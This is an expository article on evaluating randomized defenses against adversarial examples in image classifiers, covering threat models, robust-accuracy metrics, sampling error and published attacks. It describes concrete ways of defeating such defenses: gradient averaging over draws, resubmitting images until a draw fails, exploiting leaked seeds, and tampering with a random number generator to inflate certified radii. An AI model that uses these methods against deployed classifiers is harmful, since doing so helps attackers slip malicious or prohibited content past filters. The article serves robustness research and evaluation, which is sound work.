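# Evaluating randomized defenses against adversarial examples: threat models, attacks, measurement and cost

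## Randomized defenses and how classifiers are attacked

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. For example, a change too faint for people to notice can make a classifier label a photograph of a penguin as a dog. A randomized defense is a countermeasure that makes fresh random choices at each prediction, either in the classifier or in a step before it. It may resize the image by a random amount, add noise, or pick one of several networks to classify the image. The same image submitted twice then goes through two different computations and can get two different labels. This makes attacks harder to carry out, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the defense works. Several randomized defenses with impressive published scores lost nearly all of their robustness under more careful attacks.

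### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used numerical optimization to look for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image, and they found changes that were hard to see for every network they studied. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right. Optimized changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

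Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation for why a classifier that copes well with noise may still have no resistance to an attacker. Networks respond almost linearly to small changes in their input. In a weighted sum of n input values, where the weights have average size m, an attacker can shift each value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This changes the sum by εmn, which grows with n, whereas random shifts mostly cancel out. An image has thousands of values, so changes that are individually invisible can add up to a large effect.

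An input x′ is an adversarial example for x if it is close to x and the classifier mislabels it. "Close" means within the perturbation budget ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

The most common setting is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color images in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values in all, and each value is an integer from 0 to 255. The attacker can change every value by up to 8, so a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. The budget is divided by 255 because most code rescales pixel values to run from 0 to 1, though some papers write it as 0.031 or 8. Scores under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms measure robustness to different kinds of changes.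 The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets the attacker change a single value by half its range but not shift all 3,072 values by 8/255, since that change has length 1.74.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under the worst change the attacker's budget allows. Evaluators can't try every permitted change, so a published figure is the accuracy against the attacks they ran. For a deterministic classifier, the true value can only be equal or lower. Leaderboards calculate robust accuracy over the whole test set, but some papers include only images that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack, so their scores start at 100%.

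### PGD and adversarial training

An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the gradient of its loss (a number that is high when the prediction is bad) with respect to the input. For each pixel value the gradient gives the direction that makes the error worse. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of size ε in that direction and called it the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats smaller steps:

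$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x^t is the altered image after t steps, y the true label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every value changes by the same amount, α. The projection Π then brings any value that is more than ε from the original back within that limit. Attackers usually start at a random point within ε of the original, and restart from other points if they have enough compute.

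In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. If so, a network that resists PGD should also resist other attacks of this kind. But their evidence came from deterministic networks, where the attacker computes the gradient of the same function that later makes the prediction. A randomized defense makes a new random draw for each prediction, so the attacker's gradient comes from a different draw than the one used to classify the attacked image.

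The same authors turned the attack into a training method. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even on the worst permitted version of each training image:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training on the resulting images performs the outer minimization. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 levels and seven PGD steps of 2 levels each. Their network scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same architecture scored 95.2% on unaltered images after normal training.

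Those figures are out of date, but adversarial training is still the deterministic baseline that randomized defenses are compared with. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores models trained this way with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with fixed settings. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models from 2018 to 2024 on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list. However, adversarial training takes a lot of compute and lowers accuracy on clean images, and designers of randomized defenses hoped to avoid both problems.

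### Where the randomness enters

The simplest place to add randomness is the input. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resized each 299 × 299 pixel image to a random size from 299 to 330, then padded it with zeros at a random position to 331 × 331. This gives 12,528 possible versions of one image, needs no retraining and adds almost no computation. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) proposed BaRT, which draws several transformations from a pool of 25, including JPEG compression and noise, and applies them in random order with random strengths. They reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Random Noise Defense is simpler than both and only adds a little Gaussian noise to the image.

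Other designs randomize the network instead of the image. Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of each layer's activations (the intermediate values the network computes) to zero and scales up the rest. A related approach draws the network's weights from a probability distribution for each prediction.

A defender can also train several networks and draw one of them for each prediction. The attacker then needs a change to the input that fools whichever network is drawn. An ordinary ensemble instead runs all its members and combines their outputs, so each prediction takes more computation as members are added.

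A defense can add randomness at the last step, to the network's scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies the raw class scores by a random factor before releasing confidence values. This preserves the ranking of the classes, so the label never changes. The random factor disrupts black-box attacks that use small changes in the confidence values to guide their search without access to the model's internals. The paper reports improvements of up to 80% against one strong attack of this kind, but acknowledges that the defense does not hinder an attacker who uses only labels. Because the labels are unchanged, any adversarial example for the undefended network works equally well on the defended one.

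Purification passes the input through a generative model before classification to try to remove the attacker's change. Recent versions use diffusion models, which add random noise and then remove it step by step. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) is one example.

### Why designers expected randomness to help

Xie and colleagues reasoned that an iterative attack tailors its perturbation to one network, so a small geometric shift of the image would make the perturbation ineffective. The attacker cannot allow for the shift in advance because it is chosen at random at prediction time. Their first experiments seemed to support this. An attack by Carlini and Wagner, strong for its time, cut a standard network's accuracy from 100% to 0% on images it had originally classified correctly. With random resizing and padding added, the network's accuracy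 on the same altered images was 96.9%.

However, the attacker in that experiment did not know that the defense existed. DeepFool, another of the iterative attacks, also looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between two classes, so resizing or almost any other change can easily move the image back. The crude one-step method, allowed to change each value by up to 10 levels, did far more damage and left the defended network at 52.4%.

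The authors tested attackers who knew about the random layers and prepared for one fixed pattern or a small set of patterns. They wrote that an attacker who considered all 12,528 patterns would be stronger still, but that this was "computationally impossible". The defense, combined with an adversarially trained network, came second among 107 teams in a competition at the 2017 NIPS conference. It scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for adversarial training alone.

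Later designers added other explanations. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, collected several from the literature: randomness smooths away the winding parts of the decision boundary where adversarial examples tend to lie, acts like an ensemble, or presents a moving target. Most of these rest on the belief that a random classifier makes an attacker work harder. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in the otherwise skeptical *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, concede that this is true for black-box attackers with few queries, because the noise disturbs their search. They found no evidence that random pre-processing protects against a white-box attacker, who knows the weights and the distribution of the random draws.

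### Gradient masking, and what a failed attack proves

A defense can make PGD fail without removing any adversarial examples, by hiding or corrupting the gradients that such attacks rely on. Researchers call this gradient masking. For example, a defense might round pixel values to a few coarse steps before classification. The gradient through the rounding is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow and stays where it started, even though some images within the perturbation budget still fool the classifier.

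*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how common gradient masking was. The paper calls masking that results from a defense's design "obfuscated gradients" and identifies three causes. Operations such as rounding leave a gradient that is missing or wrong. Very deep computations make the gradient vanish or explode. In a randomized defense, the gradient from a single draw is a poor estimate of the direction that works across draws.

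Athalye and colleagues tested the nine defenses at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially, using only the attacker capabilities that each original paper had assumed. The two that held up were both forms of adversarial training. Nine papers from one conference can't establish a failure rate for defenses in general, but most of these had passed peer review with evaluations that overstated their robustness.

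Random resizing and padding was among the six. Its designers' strongest attack had left it with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0.0% at ε = 0.031 by averaging the gradient over many random draws at each step (expectation over transformation, or EOT), even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Sampling from the 12,528 patterns at each step was enough for the attack that Xie and colleagues had thought impossible. A similar attack with ten draws per step also reduced the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning to zero at the same ε. Its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step computed from a single draw.

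A failed attack is weak evidence that a defense works, because a defender has to show that no attack within the budget can succeed, and a list of failed attacks can't prove that. One successful attack is enough to show that a defense is broken. BaRT is a good example because its designers knew the 2018 results and tried to allow for them. Some of its transformations have no usable gradient, so they attacked it through trained stand-ins, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. PGD left it at 52% accuracy with the stand-ins, but at 25% with the same budget when they used exact gradients wherever these existed. They then tuned their own random-transformation defense to be as robust as possible. A standard attack with EOT left its accuracy at about 70%, and their improved attack reduced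 it to 6%.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of gradient masking that appear in attack results: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none, success rates do not rise with the perturbation budget, or they do not reach 100% even with an unlimited budget. They warn that these signs may not catch every case.

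Newer papers do check for some of them. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) presents a randomized defense with 76.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of ℓ∞ PGD, and notes that stochastic defenses are prone to inflated scores. Its accuracy falls steadily as the attack gets stronger and is higher under a black-box attack (81.81%) than under PGD, as it should be. However, the PGD attack averaged gradients over five random draws. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that, for a different randomized defense, raising the number of draws from five to twenty lowered robust accuracy by about 19 points at budgets from 4/255 to 8/255. The size of the drop may differ for another defense, but an evaluation that stops at five draws cannot rule out one that large.

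## What the attacker knows and how often it may try

Averaging an attack's gradient over five or twenty random draws suits an attacker who knows how a defense randomizes but cannot see the draws it will make. An attacker who could see those draws would optimize against them directly, and one who could submit the same image many times might keep trying until a draw made the defense fail. The same defense can have a different robust accuracy against each of these attackers, so a score means little unless it is reported with the type of attacker tested.

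### The choices in a threat model

A threat model states which attackers a defense should withstand. In their widely used guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask that every defense paper specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without these limits, nobody can properly test a claim of robustness, because either the defense's designers can dismiss any successful attack as outside the intended setting, or an attacker can win trivially, for example by replacing the whole image.

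The attacker's goal might be to cause any wrong label or one particular error, such as getting a malicious program labeled harmless. The attacker's capabilities include the perturbation budget. Under the guidelines, authors who evaluate a randomized defense should also state what the attacker knows about the randomness, which involves several separate choices.

| Choice | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
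|---|---|---|
| Network weights | Does not know them | Knows them all |
| Distribution of the randomness | Does not know that the defense exists | Knows each random step and its probabilities |
| Actual draws | Does not know them | Knows them in advance |
| Order of moves | Submits before the defense draws | Submits after the defense draws |
| Submissions | One per image | As many as it likes |
| Feedback | None | The label, or the score for every class |

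The usual labels "white-box" and "black-box" specify only some of these. *Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021) describes a defense that adds noise to a network's scores. Its black-box attacker knows what type of randomness the defense uses, sees the noisy scores and can send a limited number of queries, but cannot see the weights and does not know the random numbers. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) uses "gray-box" for nearly the opposite case, an attacker who knows the whole network but is unaware of the defense in front of it.

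Sharad and colleagues also distinguish practice queries from scored submissions, which papers often conflate. They define robustness through a game in which the attacker may send the classifier any input and see its label, as often as it likes. To score, the attacker must submit an altered image together with the original, and it gets only one submission per original. Practice queries don't help a white-box attacker, who can already run the same classifier, but extra submissions would, because each would be classified with a new random draw.

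### Who moves first

Let f(x; r) be the label that the defense gives to image x under random draw r, and let y be the correct label. If the defense draws after the attacker submits, the attacker has to choose one change δ that works for as many draws as possible. Its best chance of success is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \Pr_r\left[f(x+\delta; r) \ne y\right].$$

If the attacker sees the draw first, it can choose a different δ for each one. It then succeeds with probability

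$$\Pr_r\left[\text{some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \text{ gives } f(x+\delta; r) \ne y\right],$$

which is at least as high. The gap can be large. Suppose a defense picks one of two networks with equal probability, and for a certain image each network has adversarial examples but no single change fools both. An attacker who commits first succeeds half the time, while one who sees which network the defense has picked succeeds every time.

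A defender might also draw the random setting once, at installation, and keep it hidden. For an attacker with a single submission and no feedback, this is the same as a fresh draw. But the classifier is now deterministic, and every answer it returns carries information about the hidden setting. Feedback can therefore help a white-box attacker here, even though it is useless to one facing fresh draws.

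### The draw as a secret key

Most white-box evaluations let the attacker know the distribution of the randomness but not the draws, as Athalye and colleagues did when they broke the ICLR 2018 defenses. The reasoning comes from Kerckhoffs' 1883 principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key.

Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to have a secret of this kind if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A fresh random draw for each prediction meets both conditions. Their counterexample is a defense that adds one fixed random vector to the network's output. An attacker who knows the network can compute its output without the vector, then subtract that from the observed output to recover the secret.

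The analogy is limited, though, because an attacker on a randomized classifier doesn't have to guess the draw if one altered image works for most draws. An almost correct guess at an encryption key is normally worthless, so more possible keys make the system safer. Carlini and colleagues warn that an exponentially large set of possible draws, by contrast, may not make the attack exponentially harder, since an image that fools the classifier on a moderate sample of draws will often fool it on new ones. Random resizing and padding failed this way despite its 12,528 patterns.

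### Leaked seeds and tampered generators

Secrecy also depends on how the computer generates the random numbers. Most software uses a pseudorandom number generator, which computes a sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. Anyone with the same generator and seed can produce the same sequence. Programmers often set the seed to a constant in the code to make runs reproducible, and if that constant remains in the deployed version, anyone who has the code also has the seed.

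How much an attacker gains from knowing the random seed depends on when the program sets it. If the program resets the seed before every prediction, it uses the same random draws for every image, and the attacker can prepare for exactly those draws. If it sets the seed only at startup, the attacker also has to know how many random numbers the program has used since then.

Even a secret seed may not be enough. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, explain that traditional attacks on generators use some of the numbers to work out the internal state and predict later ones. Machine-learning libraries favor speed over resistance to such attacks. PyTorch's generator, which they identify as Philox, is based on a cipher that Philox's designers deliberately weakened to make it faster. An attacker on a classifier usually sees labels or scores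 rather than the random numbers themselves, which should make the state harder to recover. A defender need not rely on that. The classifier built by Sharad and colleagues picks a new random key after each image arrives and uses it to seed a cryptographic generator.

Dahiya and colleagues themselves tested a different danger, an attacker who tampers with the generator instead of predicting it. Their target was randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The method also gives a certificate: a radius R, in the ℓ2 norm, within which no change to the image can alter the label, except with a small probability of error. The radius depends on the noise level σ and on the probabilities p_A and p_B of the two most common labels:

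$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice the method estimates p_A from the noisy copies and sets p_B to 1 − p_A. At σ = 0.25, a p_A of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.32, and 0.99 gives 0.58. The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian. If someone alters the noise so that the copies agree more often, the certificate overstates the classifier's robustness.

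The attack changed a few lines in PCG64, the default generator of the NumPy library. NumPy turns each 64-bit random integer into a Gaussian value: 8 bits choose a slice of the bell curve, one bit gives the sign, and the other 55 fix the position within the slice. One version of the attack flipped sign bits so that more of the noise was positive. Another shifted the 8 slice bits, which moved values closer to zero. A setting controlled how often each change happened. The authors then certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 noisy copies each and compared the radii with those from the unmodified generator for images that got the same label in both runs.

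With every noise value forced positive, 28% of these images got a radius more than 1.5 times too large, and the worst was 81 times too large. The paper's abstract cites the 81-fold error, but with 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25 the method cannot certify a radius above about 0.8, so that image must have had a radius below 0.01 with unaltered noise, which was almost no guarantee. The 28% is more worrying because earlier tests of smoothing on ImageNet had found adversarial examples for 17% of images at 1.5 times the certified radius and for 53% at twice that radius.

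This version is also easy to detect. The Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check for Gaussian noise, gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴ on 5,000 samples. The stealthiest version, which shifted the slice bits only occasionally, had a p-value of 0.045 and passed at the usual threshold of 0.01. But it inflated the radius by more than 1.5 times for only 7% of images, and by 6 times at most. The randomness tests of NIST, the US standards agency, detected it on sequences of a million bits. It passed the simplest test in 309 of 1,000 runs, while a good generator should pass at least 980. It was not detected on sequences of 100 bits, the minimum NIST recommends for that test.

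Such an attacker needs control over the victim's software, hardware or cloud service. Dahiya and colleagues argue that this has happened before, since the US National Security Agency got a backdoored random number generator into a widely used cryptography library. A certificate based on Gaussian noise depends on the supplier not being malicious, though few defense papers would include a malicious supplier in their threat model.

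### Matching the attacker to the deployment

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers who propose a defense for security purposes to describe a realistic attacker. Such an attacker might email a malicious file to a company whose filter alerts the security staff when it blocks a file. The attacker may have studied the filter's design, and perhaps a copy of its weights, but gets one try and no useful feedback. A white-box threat model with a single submission and random draws unknown to the attacker fits this case well. Average accuracy, the probability of a correct label on one random draw, then measures the company's protection.

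If an upload filter for nudity blocks a user's image, the user can usually upload it again, perhaps from another account, and needs only one attempt to succeed. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. Their attacker needs only the label and doesn't improve the image between attempts. A randomized filter draws new randomness for each attempt, so the chance that it blocks all of them falls as the number of attempts grows. Randomness hurts the defender here because a deterministic filter would block the same image every time.

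Sharad and colleagues' game rules this attacker out by allowing one submission per original image. The limit is reasonable, because without it someone with one successful image could change a few pixels and claim a second success. The same change would probably get past a filter that refuses exact duplicates, because the altered image would likely still be adversarial and get a new draw.

Park and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who sees only the model's class scores. A paid image-recognition service that returns these scores and limits the number of queries fits this threat model.

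When an attacker can run the model on their own device, the right threat model depends on whose copy makes the decision. A phone app might check a photo on the phone before the user can send it. The user controls the machine that makes the random draws, so a skilled user can read or set the seed and retry in private. This calls for the known-randomness setting, or a harsher one, because the user can search for a favorable draw as well as a favorable image. An advertiser can likewise install an ad blocker and study its weights, but the advertisement has to get past copies on other people's computers, which make their own draws. The ordinary white-box attacker fits that case.

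### When the test is weaker than the claim

A defense can look strong simply because the attacker in the test doesn't know about it, as happened at first with random resizing and padding. Sharad and colleagues tested three randomized defenses against attackers who knew about the defense and attackers who didn't. Their own defense adds random noise to each pixel before a smoothing or color-reduction step. Region-based classification takes a majority vote over 10,000 random points around the image, and cropping-rescaling averages the network's predictions over 30 random crops.

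The researchers first used attacks computed on the undefended network. Against a targeted ℓ2 attack by Carlini and Wagner on ImageNet, their own defense labeled 70% of the altered images correctly and region-based classification 79%. They took the figure for cropping-rescaling, 40 to 65%, from its original paper. All three defenses failed when the attacker had full knowledge of them and used EOT to average over the randomness and BPDA to get past steps without a usable gradient.

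In their guidelines, Carlini and colleagues see "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner used such an attacker in a 2017 paper, but only to show that some defenses failed even against it. According to the guidelines, both regret not making that purpose clear and discourage others from citing the paper to justify such weak tests.

Limits on computing time can weaken a test in the same way. Sharad and colleagues found that more randomness forced the white-box attacks to use more iterations or larger changes. They suggested that randomized classifiers might therefore be safe where the attacker has to work in real time or keep the changes small. Carlini and colleagues dispute this kind of argument, saying that few realistic attackers can compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. The real-time argument could hold when the attacker has to alter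 a live video feed, but an attacker who has the image in advance can let the attack run overnight.

### Should the attacker know the draws?

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and test an attacker stronger than the one in the claim. If a defense is claimed to be robust only while its random draws stay secret, an attack that uses those draws does not refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues therefore hold attack papers to the defense's stated threat model, although they consider results outside it useful. In the example with two networks, giving the attacker the draws would lower the measured accuracy from 50% to 0%, but a service that draws afresh on its own hardware would still classify half of the submissions correctly.

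A fixed seed known to the attacker is an even bigger problem for randomized smoothing, whose certificate requires random noise. Lucas and colleagues point out that the noisy copies then no longer give a valid estimate of the label probabilities, so the guarantee no longer holds. In their experiments, however, measured robustness hardly changed as long as the classifier used at least five copies.

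The main argument for giving the attacker the random draws is that doing so shows where the robustness comes from. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave attackers of a purification defense the weights alone, then also the draws from one stage, then every draw. Most of the robustness disappeared once the attacker knew every draw, which suggests that the defense mainly hid the best direction of attack and removed little of the attacker's change. They add that this setting is realistic whenever an attacker learns the seed or the starting state of the random number generator. Lucas and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a randomized defense should also test a deterministic version, because it is simpler to evaluate.

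Known draws are also useful when no attacker is involved, because some researchers look for adversarial examples to find the worst that could happen to a system in ordinary use. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but a deliberate search might find it. Unlucky draws and unlucky images can both occur by accident, so an evaluator with this aim has reason to search over both. For a claim about security, the known-draw score is better reported beside the main result, as an estimate of how much robustness would remain if the seed leaked.

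## What robust accuracy means when the answer can change

A deterministic classifier gets an attacked image either right or wrong, so its robust accuracy can be found by counting. But a randomized classifier may get the same image right on one draw and wrong on the next. Sharad and colleagues point out that a set of adversarial examples then makes little sense, because whether an image belongs to it depends on the draw. They instead estimated the probability of error for each attacked image and added up the probabilities. For 100 attacked MNIST digits, every probability was 0 or 1 when the defense used no randomness. When the defense added random noise, many were between 0 and 1.

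### Three scores for one defense

Let p(x) be the probability, over the random draws, that the defense labels the attacked image x correctly. Average accuracy, written E[p], is the average of p(x) over the test images. It suits a threat model in which the attacker gets one submission and the service makes one random draw per image.

Majority-vote accuracy is the share of images that the defense labels correctly when n draws vote on the label. This measure suits a service that runs all n draws itself and returns only the winning label. As n grows, the vote becomes almost certain to return the defense's most common answer for each image, so the result depends less on luck and more on whether that answer is correct.

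Repeated-try accuracy is E[p^N]. Lucas and colleagues note that if each of N submissions gets an independent draw, the defense labels all of them correctly with probability p^N. This accuracy is the right measure for the persistent attacker on an upload filter. If the filter takes a vote on each submission, p becomes the probability that the vote is right.

Two hypothetical defenses show how far the scores can differ. Defense A has p = 0.9 on every attacked image. Defense B has p = 1 on 90% of them and p = 0 on the rest.

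| Measure | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Repeated-try accuracy, 10 tries | 34.9% | 90% |
| Majority-vote accuracy, many draws | 100% | 90% |

Defense A is far worse than B against a persistent attacker, but better than B if the service takes a majority vote over several draws. Even if A's mistakes all have the same wrong label, voting raises its accuracy to 97.2% with three draws and 99.97% with eleven. Voting can also lower accuracy. If a defense has p = 0.4 on every image and returns a single wrong label the other 60% of the time, its average accuracy is 40%, but its majority-vote accuracy falls toward zero as the number of draws grows.

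If the average accuracy is a, the accuracy over N repeated tries can therefore be anywhere from a^N, when all images have the same probability p of being classified correctly, to a, when each image is either always classified correctly or always misclassified. To narrow this range, an evaluator has to run each attacked image through the defense several times.

### Scoring by repeated submission

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, did this for purification defenses. Their protocol, which they call N-evaluation, runs each of S attacked images through the defense N times with new draws. Let A_ij be 1 if the defense mislabels image j on draw i, and 0 otherwise. The two scores are

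$$\text{Average} = 1 - \frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}, \qquad \text{Worst case} = 1 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j} \max_i A_{ij}.$$

The first estimates average accuracy. The second, the share of images the defense got right on every draw, estimates repeated-try accuracy for N tries.

Wang and colleagues advise testing each image at least as many times as the attacker can submit it, which would be five times for a laboratory whose face-recognition lock allows five attempts. Too few tests make the estimate too optimistic, as defense A shows. An evaluator who tests each image once sees 90% classified correctly, as with defense B, and can't tell that the result for each image may change. The evaluator would therefore predict 90% accuracy over ten tries, when the true figure is 34.9%.

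For an attacker with M tries, Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate exists only if N is at least M. If n of the N draws failed, the estimate for that image is

$$\binom{N-M}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n},$$

which is the share of all ways to pick M of the N draws that avoid every failure. For example, two failures in 20 draws give an estimate of 0.24 for ten tries. Simply raising the observed 0.9 to the tenth power would give 0.35.

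The paper also introduces a new attack, DiffHammer. EOT works well if one change to the image can fool most draws, but Wang and colleagues argue that this is often not the case with purification. For example, to make a classifier see a dog in a picture of a cat, an attack might push the image toward one breed. The breed that works best may differ between draws, and an average of those directions may fool none of them. They call this the gradient dilemma. For a simplified case with two groups of draws whose best perturbations lie far apart, they prove that averaging over both groups does worse than attacking only one.

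DiffHammer therefore searches for the largest group of draws that a single change can fool. At each iteration it samples ten purifications and weights each one's gradient by the estimated probability that it belongs to that group. Computing a gradient all the way back through a diffusion model is slow, so DiffHammer computes the ten gradients only as far back as the purified images, combines them, and passes the result back through one representative purification. This shortcut, called gradient grafting, is about ten times faster than computing all ten gradients in full. On the three defenses tested, full gradients would have lowered average accuracy by a further 0.6 to 3.5 points.

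The main experiments used 512 CIFAR-10 images, ε = 8/255 and N = 10. DiffPure adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model. GDMP does this four times with less noise and steers the result toward the original image. LM uses a few optimization steps to make the image more likely under the diffusion model. Each cell below gives average accuracy, followed by accuracy over all ten draws.

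| Defense | No attack | PGD with EOT | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 91.0% / 76.6% | 52.7% / 31.1% | 42.5% / 22.7% |
| GDMP | 93.3% / 83.8% | 49.4% / 36.9% | 41.6% / 27.5% |
| LM | 87.8% / 74.6% | 18.0% / 9.4% | 16.2% / 8.0% |

DiffHammer was stronger than PGD on both scores. Against DiffPure, it reached 90% of the best attack's effect on average accuracy in 20 iterations, while PGD did not reach that level in 150.

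Even without an attack, DiffPure's answers varied. It labeled unaltered images correctly 91.0% of the time, but got only 76.6% of them right on all ten draws, so someone who resubmits an ordinary photograph will sometimes get a wrong label. If all images had the same p, the ten-draw figure would have been only 39%, so the mistakes were concentrated on a minority of difficult images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, DiffPure's accuracy on unaltered images was 53.2% on average and 26.5% over ten draws.

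Purification can even weaken a network that is already robust. Wang and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network with 60.0% robust accuracy. Under the strongest attacks, average accuracy fell to about 52%, and accuracy over ten draws fell to 35%. Without DiffPure, the network is deterministic, so resubmitting an image would not have lowered its 60%.

If every submission gets an independent draw, the permitted image with the lowest p also has the lowest p^N, so the same image is the best choice for one try and for ten. The best attack for repeated tries therefore need not, in principle, be very different from EOT, although Sitawarin and colleagues, whose paper does not cover that setting, expected it to be. EOT can still miss the best image because it maximizes the average loss rather than minimizing p. This would explain why DiffHammer improved both scores at once.

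Voting would protect these defenses against resubmission because it pushes the probability of a correct answer toward 0 or 1. But Wang and colleagues note that voting also makes a randomized defense behave more like a deterministic one, and that it is slow because it requires running a diffusion model many times per image.

### Sampling error from images and from draws

All of these scores are estimates. They depend on which test images the evaluator picked and on which random draws the defense happened to make. With one draw for each of S images, a measured accuracy of a has a 95% interval of about

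$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{S}}.$$

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error from sampling images is ±12.7 percentage points for 60 images, ±4.3 for 512 and ±1 for 10,000. Purification is slow to attack, so papers about it often use a few hundred images or fewer. If two defenses are tested on separate random samples of 512 images, a five-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. Testing both on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

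More draws per image reduce only part of the error. With k draws for each image, the variance of the measured average accuracy is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{S} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{kS}.$$

The first term comes from the choice of images and the second from the draws. With 60 images and one draw each, the interval is ±7.6 points for both defenses A and B. Ten draws per image narrow it to ±2.4 for A, because every image has the same p under A. The interval for B stays at ±7.6, because B never changes its answer on a given image and the only uncertainty is how many hard images the sample contains.

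The defense's random draws can account for much of the variation in measured robust accuracy. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) ran three trials of an attack on a diffusion defense, using the same 60 images each time. With one draw per image, robust accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. When the defense combined 50 draws for each prediction, accuracy ranged from 55.0% to 58.3%. That range covers only these 60 images, and a different sample of 60 could still move the result by more than 12 points.

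Published error bars often leave out some sources of variation. Sitawarin and colleagues report 6.34 ± 0.35% accuracy under their best attack. They generated the adversarial examples once and scored them ten times with different random seeds, so the ±0.35 covers only the randomness in scoring, not the choice of test images or the randomness in the attack.

### Re-scoring finished examples

A more serious error can arise if the evaluator checks the label while the attack is still running. Many attacks on deterministic classifiers stop at the first mistake, which is safe because the same image will fool the classifier again. With a randomized defense, the mistake may have been an unlucky draw. Suppose an attack makes no progress and the defense keeps labeling the image correctly with probability 0.95. If the evaluator checks one draw after each of 100 steps, there is a 99.4% chance of seeing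 at least one mistake and wrongly recording a successful attack.

The remedy is to let the attack finish, save one image, and score it on random draws that were not used to produce or choose it. The share of correct answers is then an unbiased estimate of p for that image. Sitawarin and colleagues did this with ten new seeds. For AutoAttack, which stops at the first mistake, they also calculated accuracy by counting an image as an error if the defense mislabeled it at least once during the attack. This gave an accuracy of 77.3%, compared with 85.5% when they re-scored the finished images.

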